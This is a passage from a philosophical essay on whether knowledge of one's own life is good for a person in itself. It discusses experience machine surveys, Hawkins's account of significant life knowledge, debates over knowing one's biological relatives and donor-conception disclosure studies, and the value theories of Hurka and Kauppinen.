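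Weijers then wrote a story about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half outside it, and must now choose one. Boris won't remember choosing and will believe that he is in reality either way. Life in the machine is much more enjoyable. Weijers had 77 students say which life would be best for Boris. Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy in either life, and gave it to 81 people online.

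In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) offered 140 Americans a more enjoyable life in a machine of their own. Another 101 got the same offer but were told that all their family and friends had already gone into separate machines.

| Survey | Situation | Chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers (2014) | Nozick's original offer | 16% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Short version of the offer | 29% |
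| Hindriks and Douven | A pill instead of a machine | 53% |
| De Brigard | Already inside, life outside not described | 46% |
| De Brigard | Already inside, prison outside | 87% |
| De Brigard | Already inside, wealth in Monaco outside | 50% |
| Weijers (2014) | Boris, machine much more enjoyable | 55% |
| Cosker-Rowland | Boris, both lives equally enjoyable | 10% |
| Weijers (2018) | Own choice, machine much more enjoyable | 42% |
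| Weijers (2018) | The same, with family and friends already in machines | 68% |

De Brigard attributes the reversed results to *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for whatever one already has. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, illustrates the bias with experiments in which students randomly received either a mug or a chocolate bar. About half should have preferred the other gift, but only about 10 per cent accepted a free swap. If people favour their present lives in the same way, their refusal to enter Nozick's machine doesn't show that they value reality. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still questions Nozick's reading and names risk aversion as a second possible influence.

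The bias is probably real, but its size is uncertain. With 24 people in a group, a result of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 13 per cent chose reality when the machine was reversed, as if this were the result for the reversed machine in general. *The Chronicle of Higher Education*'s account of the study makes clear that the figure comes from the prison version, and few people would leave any comfortable life for a prison.

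Weijers's figures allow a better estimate of the effect of status quo bias. Support for the machine was about 40 points higher in the Boris story than for Nozick's offer. Weijers (2018) attributes 16 of these points to removing distractions from Nozick's wording and 12 to choosing for a stranger. Only the remaining 12 come from splitting the stranger's past between the two lives, although choosing for someone else may also weaken the bias.

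Even without any bias, the 55 per cent who chose the machine for Boris needn't be hedonists. Cosker-Rowland points out that they could think reality is good for him but so much extra pleasure is better. When the pleasure was equal, 73 of 81 people chose the real life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this study badly flawed because participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. The study should have included that option, but people with no preference should have split about evenly between the two available answers, and the results were far from even. Cosker-Rowland also asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference.

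The freebie problem is a more serious worry, since a near-hedonist could pick the real life simply because Boris gives up no pleasure for it. Together, the two Boris surveys suggest that most people would choose reality for Boris when he loses no pleasure by it, and that about half would trade it for a great deal of extra pleasure. To find out how much people think reality is worth, a survey would have to vary the extra pleasure between none and a great deal.

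Reality also includes more than true beliefs. In the last pair of surveys, the share choosing to stay in reality fell from 58 to 32 per cent when their family and friends were gone. Anyone who stayed would still know the truth about their life, so a large part of what had kept people there was apparently the company of family and friends. The comparison isn't perfect, because life without one's family is also sadder.

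The pill was more popular than the machine, perhaps because it didn't deceive anyone. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, it changes how people feel without changing how they perceive the world. But someone who takes the pill also keeps their real friends and real work, so this result can't separate the value of knowing about one's life from the value of what is in it.

### The missing comparison

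A third version of Kneer and Haybron's story, in which the man knows that his friends despise him and is just as cheerful, could test the knowledge thesis. His circumstances and mood would match those of the man who doesn't know, so any difference in the ratings would have to come from the knowledge or from what readers inferred from it. Unfortunately, readers would infer a lot, because a man who stays cheerful while knowing that he is despised seems either very wise or slightly unstable.

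The case of the two foresters, Ines and Ruth, would make a better experiment because nobody has betrayed them. Researchers could write four versions of one forester's life, in which her wood is either standing or flattened and she either hears about it or doesn't, but she enjoys her last years equally in all four. Each participant would read only one version and rate how well her life went for her. The freebie problem wouldn't arise because nobody would be choosing between two lives.

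The two versions with a flattened wood matter most. A higher rating for the forester who had heard the news would fit the knowledge thesis, and a lower rating would fit the known-events thesis. Equal ratings would fit the unknown-events thesis if both were lower than the ratings for a standing wood, and would fit hedonism if all four were the same. The ratings would be harder to interpret if many people accepted both the knowledge thesis and the known-events thesis, because the two effects would partly cancel out.

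Participants might refuse to believe that a woman who knew she had lost her life's work was as happy as one who hadn't heard about the loss. Researchers could check for this by asking how happy each woman was, as Bronsteen and colleagues did with their characters. If ratings varied as much as in those two studies, reliably detecting a difference of 0.3 points on the seven-point scale would also take roughly 200 to 300 readers per version.

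### Are ordinary people's judgements evidence?

Suppose someone ran this experiment and most people rated the forester higher when she knew. That result could matter to philosophers, even though a vote doesn't settle what well-being is, because they already appeal to popular opinion in their argument from the experience machine. A survey can test whether most people would refuse to plug in, and changing the story can test whether the value of reality best explains their refusal. The results can weaken a philosopher's argument even if the participants are wrong about well-being.

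A more ambitious claim is that happiness probably matters most *because* most people think so. Bronsteen and colleagues think a theory of well-being has to start from what people believe about how to live, though they don't claim that their results settle the matter. They add that it is hard to see why anyone should be interested in a good that no actual person cares about. This demand is reasonable but easy to meet, since plenty of people care about not being deceived by their husbands or wives, whatever the average rating of a deceived stranger. An objective list theorist could meet it and still think that the majority gives the truth too little weight.

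People's first answers may also be unreliable. Weijers (2013) argues that we respond to strange stories partly by unconsciously matching them to our own experiences, and that we can't tell afterwards which details produced the response. In a note to the 2014 paper, Weijers reports asking non-philosophers the simple question of whether an event could make their life go better or worse if they never experienced any of its effects. They answered confidently, but often contradicted themselves when asked about being insulted behind their backs. This is an impression from conversation, not a measured result, but it is a reason to avoid reading a worked-out theory into anyone's survey answer.

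Philosophers have had more practice with thought experiments than other people, but they were only slightly more consistent when Guido Löhr tested both groups in 2018 with several versions of the experience machine, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers ignored or embellished some part of the story, compared with 39 per cent of the laypeople. One philosopher explained that he couldn't ignore his girlfriend's feelings. Philosophers have also read the textbooks that treat the machine as a refutation of hedonism, which may make it harder for them to react to the story afresh.

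Philosophers seem to hold different views from the public, though the gap may be smaller than it looks. In a survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, which Bronsteen and colleagues cite, 53 per cent of philosophers accepted an objective list theory, 19 per cent a desire theory and 13 per cent hedonism. Hedonists think that only pleasure counts, but the participants who gave most weight to happiness also gave some to achievement and to getting what one wants. Someone who judges this way could accept an objective list theory with pleasure at the top of the list.

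We also know little about people outside the English-speaking world. Kneer and Haybron warn in *The Folk Concept of the Good Life* that their results may hold only for American speakers of English, and mention the linguist Anna Wierzbicka's suggestion that many languages have no equivalent of "good life". Researchers collected 7,551 definitions of happiness from people in twelve countries for *Lay Definitions of Happiness across Nations*. The most common kind described an inner state, feeling or attitude. That fits the American finding that "happy" is mainly a psychological word, but how someone defines happiness doesn't show whether they think a happily deceived person is doing well.

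These limits matter more for the knowledge thesis than for the case against hedonism. Participants in both Cosker-Rowland's research and Kneer and Haybron's gave some weight to things beyond a person's experience, although the questions were quite different. But no survey described here shows how many people would accept the knowledge thesis if the stories had no unfaithful husbands or false friends.

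## Which truths about a life matter, and how well must they be known?

In its simplest form, the knowledge thesis is that every true belief about one's own life is good to have. It implies that Anna would be slightly better off if she remembered what she had for lunch on every Tuesday of 1998, and that enough memories like these could make up for being wrong about her husband. Hardly anyone would accept this. Hawkins can't say what she did on most days of any given year, and doubts that remembering it all would make her much better off. A defender of the thesis therefore has to say which facts count and how well a person must know them.

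### The important facts of a life

Hawkins proposes several kinds of important fact and accepts that others could be added. One kind is what a person has done, why they did it, and what has happened to them. The big events that set the direction of the life matter individually. Hawkins would be missing an important part of her life if she forgot that she went to graduate school in philosophy. She would also be missing something if she remembered only that she went. She needs a good number of smaller memories to give her a sense of those years, though it hardly matters which ones. Two people who shared a flat then could remember different evenings and each know their own past well enough.

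People also need to know about the others in their lives, and the larger the part someone plays, the more there is to know. This includes how the relationship has developed, what each person has wanted from it and how they feel about each other. Nobody has to know everything other people feel about them, but Hawkins thinks that someone who is completely wrong about an important person does not know the significant facts of their own life.

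Finally, people need to know how their projects have turned out and why. It is hard to understand why a project succeeded or failed without some general knowledge of the society around it. A shopkeeper who blames her laziness for her shop's failure, when the real cause was the closure of the town's only factory, knows that her shop failed but not why.

These categories fit the standard examples well. Kagan's businessman is wrong about his wife, his children and his company. The categories are less helpful in borderline cases, because Hawkins gives no rule for deciding which facts are important. A rough test is to ask how much else a person gets wrong because of the mistake. Anna is also wrong about why her husband worked late, what he was thinking on their anniversaries and what she has meant to him. Someone who misremembers the year they bought a car has little else to correct. The test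 isn't perfect, because some facts seem important even when being wrong about them leads to few other mistakes. A soldier who never learns that a shot he fired killed someone may have few other false beliefs as a result.

### How much is enough?

Hawkins suggests that the relevant good is *significant life knowledge*, which people have when they are right about every main part of their life and know a fair amount of the detail. She sets the threshold fairly high but thinks that knowledge beyond it adds nothing, partly because most people think a little too well of themselves and this often seems harmless to her. A moderately funny man who believes he is very funny can still be above the threshold if he is right about most other things.

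Suppose Anna is right about everything in her life except her marriage. If reaching the threshold only takes enough true beliefs, she may well reach it, and then she loses nothing by being wrong about her husband, which is what opponents of the knowledge thesis think. Hawkins's remark about important people implies that Anna falls short, so knowing certain facts must be compulsory, just as one dangerous mistake in a driving test fails a candidate who did everything else well.

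It is then unclear how much Anna has lost. If significant life knowledge is a single good that people either have or lack, she has none of it. This implausibly makes her no better off, as far as knowledge goes, than the person in Nozick's tank, who is wrong about nearly everything. It also implausibly implies that she would lose nothing more if her business partner began deceiving her too.

A more plausible view is that the value of life knowledge rises as a person's understanding of their life improves, and levels off once that understanding is good enough. Hawkins says only that extra knowledge is neutral *above* the threshold, which is consistent with this view. We could also apply the threshold separately to each important part of a life. Anna would then get no value from her beliefs about her marriage, which is a great loss, but she would still get the full value of knowing about her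 friends and her work.

The threshold also changes the earlier numerical example, which gave 3 points for any true belief about whether one is loved or about the fate of a wood. Ines spent twenty years on her wood, so she presumably needs to know that it was destroyed. But if the wood had survived and the letter had told her only that one tree by the gate had died, her true belief about the tree would have added no points.

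### Forgetting one's children

Unlike Anna, who has false beliefs about her husband, the mother with dementia in Hawkins's example may have no beliefs about her children at all. She has forgotten them and doesn't miss them. If she has still lost something, then avoiding false beliefs about one's life isn't enough. Hawkins thinks it is important for parents to know that they have children, and to know and appreciate many things about them. A mother with dementia may lose this knowledge bit by bit, forgetting first what her son does for a living, then his name, and eventually that she has a son. Her loss seems to grow as she forgets more, which is another reason to doubt that life knowledge is all or nothing.

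She loses other things too. She can no longer look forward to her son's visits or ask about his work, and perhaps she can't love him as she used to. Anyone who thinks that loving relationships are good in themselves can explain much of her misfortune without giving knowledge any value of its own.

The known-events thesis provides another explanation. If her children's happiness benefits her only while she knows about it, she loses that benefit when she forgets them. To distinguish this thesis from the knowledge thesis, we need a case where she forgets something bad, as with the two foresters. Suppose she also had a daughter who died at the age of nine, and she forgets the death. On the known-events thesis she is better off in one way, because the death no longer reduces her well-being, whereas on the knowledge thesis she is worse off in one way, because she no longer knows one of the most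 important facts of her life. Whether anyone should remind her is a separate question, because she would hear the news as if for the first time.

Many people would be glad that the mother had been spared the grief and still find it sad that she no longer knew. This mixed reaction fits a combination of the two theses, but it also fits hedonism combined with a feeling that someone ought to remember the girl. It is therefore weak evidence about what is good for the mother.

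### True belief or knowledge?

So far "knowing" has meant little more than being right, but philosophers usually require more. Hawkins describes Mary, who is abroad and can't get news of a project she has worked on. She believes it is a success because she always believes good things about herself. She happens to be right, but she doesn't know that the project succeeded.

The traditional explanation is that knowledge is justified true belief, and Mary's belief isn't justified. On one account, a belief is justified if the person's evidence supports it; on another, it is justified if it comes from a reliable process, such as good eyesight. Counterexamples have persuaded most philosophers that a true belief justified in either way can still fall short of knowledge. If Claire looks at a clock that stopped at four, and it happens to be four, she has good evidence and a true belief but doesn't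 know the time. A driver with reliable eyesight may correctly believe she sees a barn when she looks at the only real one in a district full of fake barn fronts, but she would have believed the same of any of the fakes. Both people are right by luck, which seems incompatible with knowledge.

Hawkins thinks this kind of luck makes no difference to well-being. She imagines a baseball player with one chance to play in front of talent scouts. His drunken coach writes down the wrong date, but the player misremembers it and happens to arrive on the right day. A scout recruits him, and he would have gained nothing more by knowing the date. That example is about usefulness, but Hawkins thinks the same is true of things that are good in themselves. If Rebecca is about to leave the country for eight years, but meets George by chance in a park and marries him instead, the fact that her happy marriage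 nearly didn't happen doesn't make it any worse for her. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, similarly argues that a good cup of coffee is no better for having come from a reliable machine.

Hawkins's main example is Julia, whose beliefs about her life are all true, but only by luck. Julia believes that she has been married to Charles for years, that they have travelled the world together and liked Africa best, and that he loves her. Hawkins admits that it takes some science fiction to imagine such a case, but can't see how Julia's life would have been better for her if her beliefs had depended less on luck. Hawkins concludes that true belief is what matters, though she has struggled with the question and expects many readers to disagree.

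Nozick seems to have thought otherwise. In *The Examined Life* (1989), where he returned to the experience machine, he suggests that we want to *track* reality. Hawkins replies that Julia did track it, because her beliefs changed whenever the world did, if only by luck. But this is a weak sense of tracking. Nozick's own theory of knowledge requires a belief to be *sensitive*, which means roughly that the person wouldn't hold it if it were false. Julia's beliefs about Charles always matched his feelings, but nothing ensured that they would have changed if he had stopped loving her.

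Sensitivity is a demanding requirement, though. Suppose Beth's husband is faithful but would have lied as skilfully as Anna's if he had been unfaithful. Beth would have trusted him either way, so her belief isn't sensitive. If well-being required tracking in Nozick's strict sense, Beth would be missing the same good as Anna, even though she is right about her marriage and few people would feel sorry for her.

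Still, Beth's belief that her husband loves her comes from how he has treated her, and he has treated her that way because he loves her. Julia's belief that she enjoyed Africa has no such connection with her having been there, so it isn't really a memory. People who think that something is missing from Julia's life may be responding to this. They could require that a person's beliefs about their life come from the life itself, a requirement that Beth meets and Julia doesn't.

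The coffee comparison doesn't rule this out, because some things get their value from their history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, which people value more than an exact copy. But a dress can be more precious without being better for anyone, and it is hard to say what Julia herself has missed.

Whichever of these states is the right one, it has to include truth, so the knowledge thesis implies that an event can harm someone who never learns of it. Ruth's belief that her wood was standing was true before the storm and false afterwards. On the earlier figures, this lowered her score on the knowledge thesis from 8 to 5, although she noticed nothing. This should trouble anyone who rejects the unknown-events thesis on the grounds that distant events can't harm people who never hear of them. A defender can reply that Ruth is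 harmed by now being wrong about something she spent twenty years on, rather than by the fall of the trees, but the storm still made her worse off without her knowing it.

### Do people need to know their biological relatives?

Counting a person's biological origins among the important facts of their life is much more controversial than counting their marriage. In *Family History*, Velleman (2005) argues that it is wrong to conceive a child using sperm or eggs from an anonymous donor, because the child will be cut off from people who could show them what they are like. He thinks children need to be acquainted with their biological relatives, so information about the donor isn't enough.

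Velleman's argument starts from the fact that we can't put much of what we know about ourselves into words. We would recognise our own manner, temperament and way of thinking in another person more easily than we could describe them. Introspection doesn't show us these traits from the outside, and mirrors don't show them reliably because we tend to pose. We can see them in relatives who share them, and those relatives' lives also show us what someone with such traits can become. Even relatives we dislike can serve as a warning. Velleman concludes that "biological origins needn't be worth embracing in order to be worth knowing".

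Family history also gives people material for their own life stories. Velleman's great-grandparents moved from Ukraine to London and then to New York. He wonders whether the quality that sometimes makes him a malcontent also made them emigrate, and whether he too could give up one home for a better one.

In much of this argument, relatives matter as a *means* to self-knowledge. The argument could succeed without showing that knowing one's relatives is good in itself, but it would be weaker if people could learn the same things about themselves in other ways.

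Haslanger (2009), in *Family, Ancestry and Self*, argues that people can know themselves without knowing their biological relatives. She is not against contact, and has worked to build close relationships with the birth families of her two adopted children. But she points out that we also learn about ourselves from friends, from characters in books and films, and from the people who bring us up. She adds that we already need some self-knowledge to tell which relatives resemble us.

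Our judgements of resemblance can also be unreliable. A friend once remarked that Haslanger's son looks like her, which nobody had mentioned before, and said that people overlook the likeness because he is Black and she is white. Velleman admits that his link with his great-grandparents' characters is "imaginative speculation". Haslanger replies that adopted and donor-conceived people can also speculate, using whatever information they have, without meeting their relatives. On the knowledge thesis, speculation is valuable in itself only if it turns out to be true. *Our Sense of Self* (2019) asks how accurate people's self-conceptions are when family history has shaped them.

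Haslanger also asks what Velleman means by calling acquaintance with relatives a "basic good". She thinks the most reasonable reading is that people need it for a good life, though not for a minimally decent one. She rejects this claim because she knows many adopted people who have no contact with their birth families and whose lives are good by any ordinary standard. This is a strong reply to the claim that contact is necessary, but it doesn't show that contact has no value, since people can have good lives without many things that would have made those lives better.

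Haslanger accepts that contact with biological relatives can be valuable in some societies, and compares it to Adam Smith's example of a linen shirt. The Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, but a labourer in Smith's Europe would have been ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. Similarly, people who can't answer questions about their biological family may face stigma where others expect them to have answers. Haslanger would rather change that expectation than make every family fit it. If she is right, the importance of knowing one's ancestry depends partly on where one lives.

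The two philosophers are closer on honesty than on contact. Haslanger suggests that children should have access to basic knowledge of their origins where it is available, and says that if honesty about origins is a basic good, it is wrong to lie to children about them. Daniel Groll takes a position between the two. Skow (2023) explains in *Groll on Bionormativity and the Value of Genetic Knowledge* that Groll thinks parents who use a donor should choose one who agrees in advance that the child may learn who the donor is.

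A person could know that their parents used a donor, know who the donor was, or know the donor personally. Hawkins's categories give more support to the first than to the other two, because it is a fact about how the person's life began and about the parents who raised them, while the donor may never have been part of their life. Not knowing is also more serious if the child has been led to believe other things that are false. A boy who wrongly thinks he got his temper from his father has made a small mistake, but if his family keeps inventing stories to protect the secret, he may be left with many larger ones.

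### Children who learn early, late or never

Researchers at Cambridge have followed a group of British families since the children were babies, including families who used a sperm donor, an egg donor or a surrogate. *The role of age of disclosure of biological origins* (Ilioi, Blake and colleagues, 2016) covers 87 of the families who used a donor or surrogate, along with 54 who conceived naturally, when the children were 14. In 31 of the 87, the parents had not told the child about the donor or surrogate. The researchers couldn't question these children without risking the secret, so they relied on the mothers.

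Mothers who had told their children and mothers who hadn't gave much the same answers. On a questionnaire about problems in family relationships, where a score of 30 marks a clinical problem, the averages were 12.1 for families who had told and 12.9 for those who hadn't. The average for natural conception was 11.5. Mothers' ratings of the children's emotional and behavioural difficulties didn't differ significantly either. Among the families who had told, however, the child's age at the time seemed to matter:

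| | Told by age 3 | Told at 4–6 | Told at 7–14 | Not told by 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of families | 21 | 25 | 10 | 31 |
| Family problems, mother's score | 8.1 | 9.5 | 21.2 | 12.9 |
| Family problems, child's score | 10.7 | 16.0 | 21.9 | not asked |
| Child's well-being score | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.4 | not asked |

Children who had learned before the age of 7 reported fewer family problems and somewhat greater well-being than those who learned later.

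Golombok, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *A Longitudinal Study of Families Formed Through Third-Party Assisted Reproduction*, returned to the families when the children were 20. They compared 65 families who had used assisted reproduction with 52 who hadn't, and found no overall difference in psychological well-being or family relationships. Again, children who had learned about their origins before age 7 got on better with their mothers. According to the University of Cambridge, 12.5 per cent of those who learned before 7 reported problems in family relationships, compared with 50 per cent of those who learned later. Only 31 young adults from the assisted reproduction families completed the questionnaires, so both percentages come from small groups. By the time the children were 20, all the parents who had used a surrogate had told them, compared with 88 per cent of those who had used an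 egg donor and 42 per cent of those who had used a sperm donor.

Early telling may not have caused the better relationships. Ilioi and colleagues point out that mothers who already get on well with their children may find it easier to be open with them. Parents who had used a surrogate also tended to tell their children earlier, and those families may have been closer for other reasons. A child told at 12 also learns that their parents have hidden the truth for 12 years, which could be upsetting whatever the secret was.

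Golombok and colleagues cite Velleman as one source of the assumption that children do worse without a genetic link to both parents, and their results count against it. The results are less relevant to Velleman's main argument in *Family History*, which is about self-knowledge. The questionnaires covered things like family conflict, optimism and self-esteem, but not how accurately the young people understood their own characters. Researchers could test Velleman's argument by comparing people who know their biological relatives with people who don't, and checking how closely each person's self-description matches their friends' descriptions of them.

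The findings are only about the effects of knowing one's origins, so they can't show whether knowing is good in itself. They can still help parents decide whether to tell their child. If telling a young child does no harm and may do some good, parents can choose to be open without first settling whether the child would lose anything by never knowing.

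## Why would knowing be good for a person in itself?

To show that a child would lose something by never knowing the truth, a defender of the knowledge thesis needs a reason to value it that doesn't depend on its effects. Objective list theorists usually treat the goodness of knowledge as a basic fact about well-being. Other philosophers try to derive it from something more fundamental, but their arguments mostly support the value of understanding the world in general. Extending those arguments to the value of knowing about one's own marriage is surprisingly hard.

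### Knowledge on the list

Parfit's sample list of good things, in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, includes moral goodness, rational activity, being a good parent, knowledge and the awareness of true beauty. His bad things include being betrayed, slandered, manipulated and deceived. A person can lack knowledge without being deceived. Ruth doesn't know that her wood has gone, but nobody deceived her, so she lacks one of Parfit's goods and suffers none of his bads. Anna lacks the same good and was also deceived. Someone who thinks that only the deception matters could therefore hold an objective list theory, pity Anna and still reject the knowledge thesis.

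Parfit adds that, according to objective list theorists, people want to avoid being deceived because it is bad for them, whereas desire theorists think it is bad for them because they want to avoid it.

Some lists come closer to including knowledge of one's own life. James Griffin, whom Hooker (2024) counts as an objective list theorist, includes understanding oneself and one's world. Hooker's own list, in *Fittingness and well-being*, includes *important* knowledge. Some things are important to know because they explain a great deal, but Hooker thinks that knowledge about oneself, and about the people and things closely connected with oneself, can be more important than knowledge of general truths. Neera Badhwar, whose theory of well-being follows Aristotle's, similarly thinks that a worthwhile life requires being in touch with the important facts of one's own life.

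The usual argument for putting something on the list of things that are good for a person in themselves is a comparison of two lives. Hooker's earlier work describes a satisfied man who is wrong about his friends, his learning and his creations. If an equally satisfied man who is right about them all is better off, satisfaction isn't the only thing that matters for well-being. But the second man also has the friends and the accomplishments, so the comparison supports the list as a whole better than it supports including knowledge.

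Critics complain that objective list theories identify which things are good for people without explaining why. Fletcher replies, as Kauppinen (2022) reports in *Epistemic Welfare Bads and Other Failures of Reason*, that every explanation has to end somewhere, and that explanations of well-being end quickly. Hedonists are in much the same position, because they can say little about why pleasure is good. Their theory is simpler because it has one unexplained good instead of several, but it doesn't explain that good any better.

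Kauppinen finds the reply disappointing and thinks the lack of an explanation causes a further problem. A belief can be false, unjustified, right only by luck, trivial, or unconnected to the person's other beliefs. A bare list gives us no principled way to rank these defects, so we have to rely on intuition for each one. Life knowledge has this problem too. Philosophers disagree about whether Julia's lucky true beliefs are as good as knowledge, and about how much Anna loses by being wrong about one part of her life. If we knew *why* knowledge was good for people, we might be able to answer both questions.

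### A match between mind and world

In lectures at Oxford, Hurka (2024) explains the value of knowledge by comparing it with achievement. Learning a fact brings a person's mind into line with the world, and achieving a goal brings the world into line with their mind. The person in Nozick's tank has neither knowledge nor achievement. According to Kauppinen, Hurka wrote in 2020 that both are forms of a single value, rational connection to reality.

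Hurka holds that a true belief is knowledge only if the facts that make it true also help to explain why the believer is justified in holding it, so a belief that is true only by luck doesn't count. When you see a sheep in a field, for instance, the sheep causes the experience that is your evidence. Hurka thinks this connection adds value of its own. He relies on the philosopher G. E. Moore's principle of *organic unities*, that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. Two things worth 5 each might be worth 15 together when connected in the right way.

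This supports the earlier suggestion that a person's beliefs about their life should come from the life itself, as Beth's belief in her husband's love does. On this view, Julia would lack the full value of knowledge because her beliefs are true only by luck, though Hurka gives even a lucky true belief some value.

He also gives some value to false beliefs that fit the evidence, and tentatively ranks them above true beliefs that don't. He thinks a scientist who carefully develops a false theory has done better than one who guesses the right answer. This has an odd consequence for Anna, who has twenty years of evidence that her husband is faithful. The more skilfully her husband lies, the better justified her belief is, and so the better her life is in one respect.

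In the second lecture, Hurka (2024) judges which truths are most worth knowing by how much of the world they cover and how many other truths the person has used them to explain. A law of physics can do well on both measures, while the number of blades of grass on a lawn does badly on both. To illustrate the second measure, Hurka gives each known truth one unit of value, plus one for every other known truth it has helped the person to explain. Seven unconnected truths are worth 7 units. If one of them explains the other six, they are worth 13. If one explains two others directly, and each of those explains two more, they are worth 17.

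Facts about one's own life score low on the first measure. Anna's marriage, for example, involves only two people and a few decades. Such facts can score higher on the second. Hurka says that we can have valuable understanding of something as limited as a friend's personality. Suppose Anna has noticed six odd habits of her husband's and can't explain any of them. Knowing about the habits is worth 6 units. If she also knew about his affairs, and saw that they explained all six habits, her knowledge would be worth 13. The loss of Ruth's wood explains almost nothing else in her life, so knowing about it would be worth about one unit, roughly the same as knowing how many blades of grass are on her lawn.

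Hurka's measures also don't depend on whose life a truth is about. They are formal, as he says, and depend on a truth's extent and connections rather than its subject. If a neighbour works out that Anna's husband is having affairs, and sees how much this explains, the neighbour gains as much of this good as Anna would have by finding out. That may be right if knowledge is good because minds ought to match the world. But the measures leave out the idea that the truth about Anna's marriage matters to how well *her* life goes in a way that it doesn't matter to the neighbour's.

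In a review of Hurka's *The Best Things in Life*, Kraut raises other objections to the preference for general truths. He doubts that a count of all the grass in the universe would be more worth having than a count for a single lawn. He also thinks Hurka must rank a Hitler biographer's knowledge well below a theoretical physicist's. The lectures partly answer these objections. In them, Hurka says that extra extent adds less and less value, and that a historian can use one particular battle to explain many later events.

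Kraut's more basic objection is to Hurka's method of asking, as he often does, which of two imaginary worlds is better and then drawing conclusions about what benefits the people in them. Kraut replies that a world with benevolent people may be better than one without them even if benevolence doesn't benefit the benevolent. Likewise, an accurate mind might be an excellent thing, as a Vermeer is, without its accuracy benefiting the person who has it. Kauppinen similarly asks what anyone gains from a rational connection to the world if luck would give them what they want just as well.

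### What reason aims at

Kauppinen's own answer is a form of perfectionism. It starts from the idea that it is good for someone to flourish as the kind of being they fundamentally are. Traditional perfectionists say that we are fundamentally human beings and should develop the capacities typical of humans. But Hooker observes that humans also have capacities for greed and envy, and developing those would not benefit anyone.

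Kauppinen therefore looks for the capacities that define us as individual selves. He argues that our desires and values aren't enough to define us, because other people can implant desires in us by manipulation, and those aren't fully our own. He concludes that we are defined partly by how we judge and respond to the desires and impressions we find in ourselves, which makes reason one of our self-defining capacities. Another is the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant feeling.

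The next premise is that a capacity has an aim, and that we flourish by achieving that aim, not merely by using the capacity well. This matters when someone is deceived. Anna may reason perfectly from the evidence she has, so if only good reasoning counted, she would be missing nothing. Von Kriegstein (2024) makes this kind of objection to another form of perfectionism. He thinks it can't explain the value of knowledge because it is not sensitive enough to the difference between success and failure.

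Kauppinen asks what we aim at when we reason about how things are. We try to find out what is true, why it is true, and how it fits with the rest of what we believe. He concludes that we aim to grasp subjects fundamental enough to contribute to a coherent explanatory model of the world. Someone who grasps car engines in this way knows facts about them and can also work out what would have happened if a part had moved differently. Since achieving the aim of reasoning is part of flourishing, this kind of understanding is good for the person who has it.

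On Kauppinen's account, surprisingly, an isolated true belief is not good in itself. If you step outside and see that it is raining, you learn something true, but you hardly use your reason and you don't understand the world any better. Likewise, a false belief or a gap in your knowledge is bad in itself only if it contributes to a misunderstanding or a lack of understanding. So Kauppinen has to reject the knowledge thesis in its simplest form. When Ines opens the letter about her wood, learning what it says is, in itself, about as good for her as noticing the rain would be.

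A defender of the thesis might reply that a life is also something to be understood. Hawkins never thought isolated facts were what mattered, and her account of significant life knowledge includes knowing why things happened. Kauppinen doesn't restrict the benefit to the deepest subjects either. He thinks it is better to reason well and come to understand chess, a comparatively shallow subject, than to reason badly and grasp atomic physics by luck. If understanding chess can be good for someone, then presumably understanding a life can be too. But this gives Anna no more reason to understand her own life than to understand chess, and a biographer could benefit as much from studying her life as she could.

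Kauppinen also says that nobody can fail at reasoning about a question they never take up. So if Anna has never wondered whether her husband is faithful, her mistake isn't a failure of theoretical reason. This is hard to accept for anyone who thinks she is badly off because it has never occurred to her to ask.

The result depends on how much Kauppinen includes in the aim of reason. Someone trying to work out who left the gate open is reasoning, but seems to want only the answer. Kauppinen would say that reasoning has its own aim, whatever the reasoner wants. A critic could accept this and still think the aim is only to answer the question correctly. In that case, an isolated true belief would be good for a person who reached it by reasoning, and the knowledge thesis would fit the theory much better.

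### Knowing as part of friendship

Kauppinen allows one possible exception. Suppose friendship is good in itself and people can't be friends without certain true beliefs about each other. It is hard to see, for example, how you could be friends with someone without correctly believing that they like you. That belief would then be a *constituent* of the friendship, meaning that it is part of the friendship and not just a cause of it. Without the belief, you would lack the good of friendship, even if true beliefs had no value of their own. Hooker similarly thinks that deep personal relationships require people to know each other very well and to feel strong, lasting affection.

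If this is right, we may not need to count knowledge as a separate good to explain the deception cases. But the explanation works better for some cases than others. Delphine's husband cares nothing for her, so they would have no loving relationship even if she knew everything about him. She lacks his love, and her false belief only hides this from her.

Anna's case is different if her husband is fond of her despite the affairs. The affection is then mutual, but Anna doesn't know him nearly as well as she thinks. On Hooker's account, that makes the relationship less deep, so her ignorance is part of the problem. Telling her about the affairs might deepen the relationship, because she would know him better, but it might also end it.

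The explanation works best for the mother with dementia, whose children still love her, and for people who are loved and don't believe it.

Other goods can depend on a person's beliefs in a similar way. Hooker says that, on an objective list theory, people are not choosing autonomously if they are deluded about facts that bear on their choice. If autonomy is good in itself, Anna has lost some of it each time she decided to stay. Kagan's businessman, whose partner has been stealing from the company, has achieved much less than he believes. A theorist who lists relationships, autonomy and achievement can explain most of what seems wrong with these lives without listing knowledge.

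To find out whether knowledge adds anything, we need a truth that no longer affects any relationship, choice or achievement. Suppose a widow suspected for years that her husband had married her for her money. Long after his death, she could read a letter proving that he loved her. Their relationship is over, and none of her decisions depend on the answer. If reading the letter would benefit her apart from the relief it brings, then knowledge must be good for her in itself. Many people would want her to read it. But her relief would be considerable and hard to ignore, and someone might also say that the letter completes the relationship.

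### Harm or lack?

Kauppinen, following Kagan, calls a misfortune *privatively* bad if it is only the absence of something good, such as not being happy, and *robustly* bad if it makes a life worse in itself, such as being unhappy. False belief could be either. If it is only privatively bad, Anna's false belief about her husband's fidelity leaves her no worse off in this respect than a wife who has no opinion about it.

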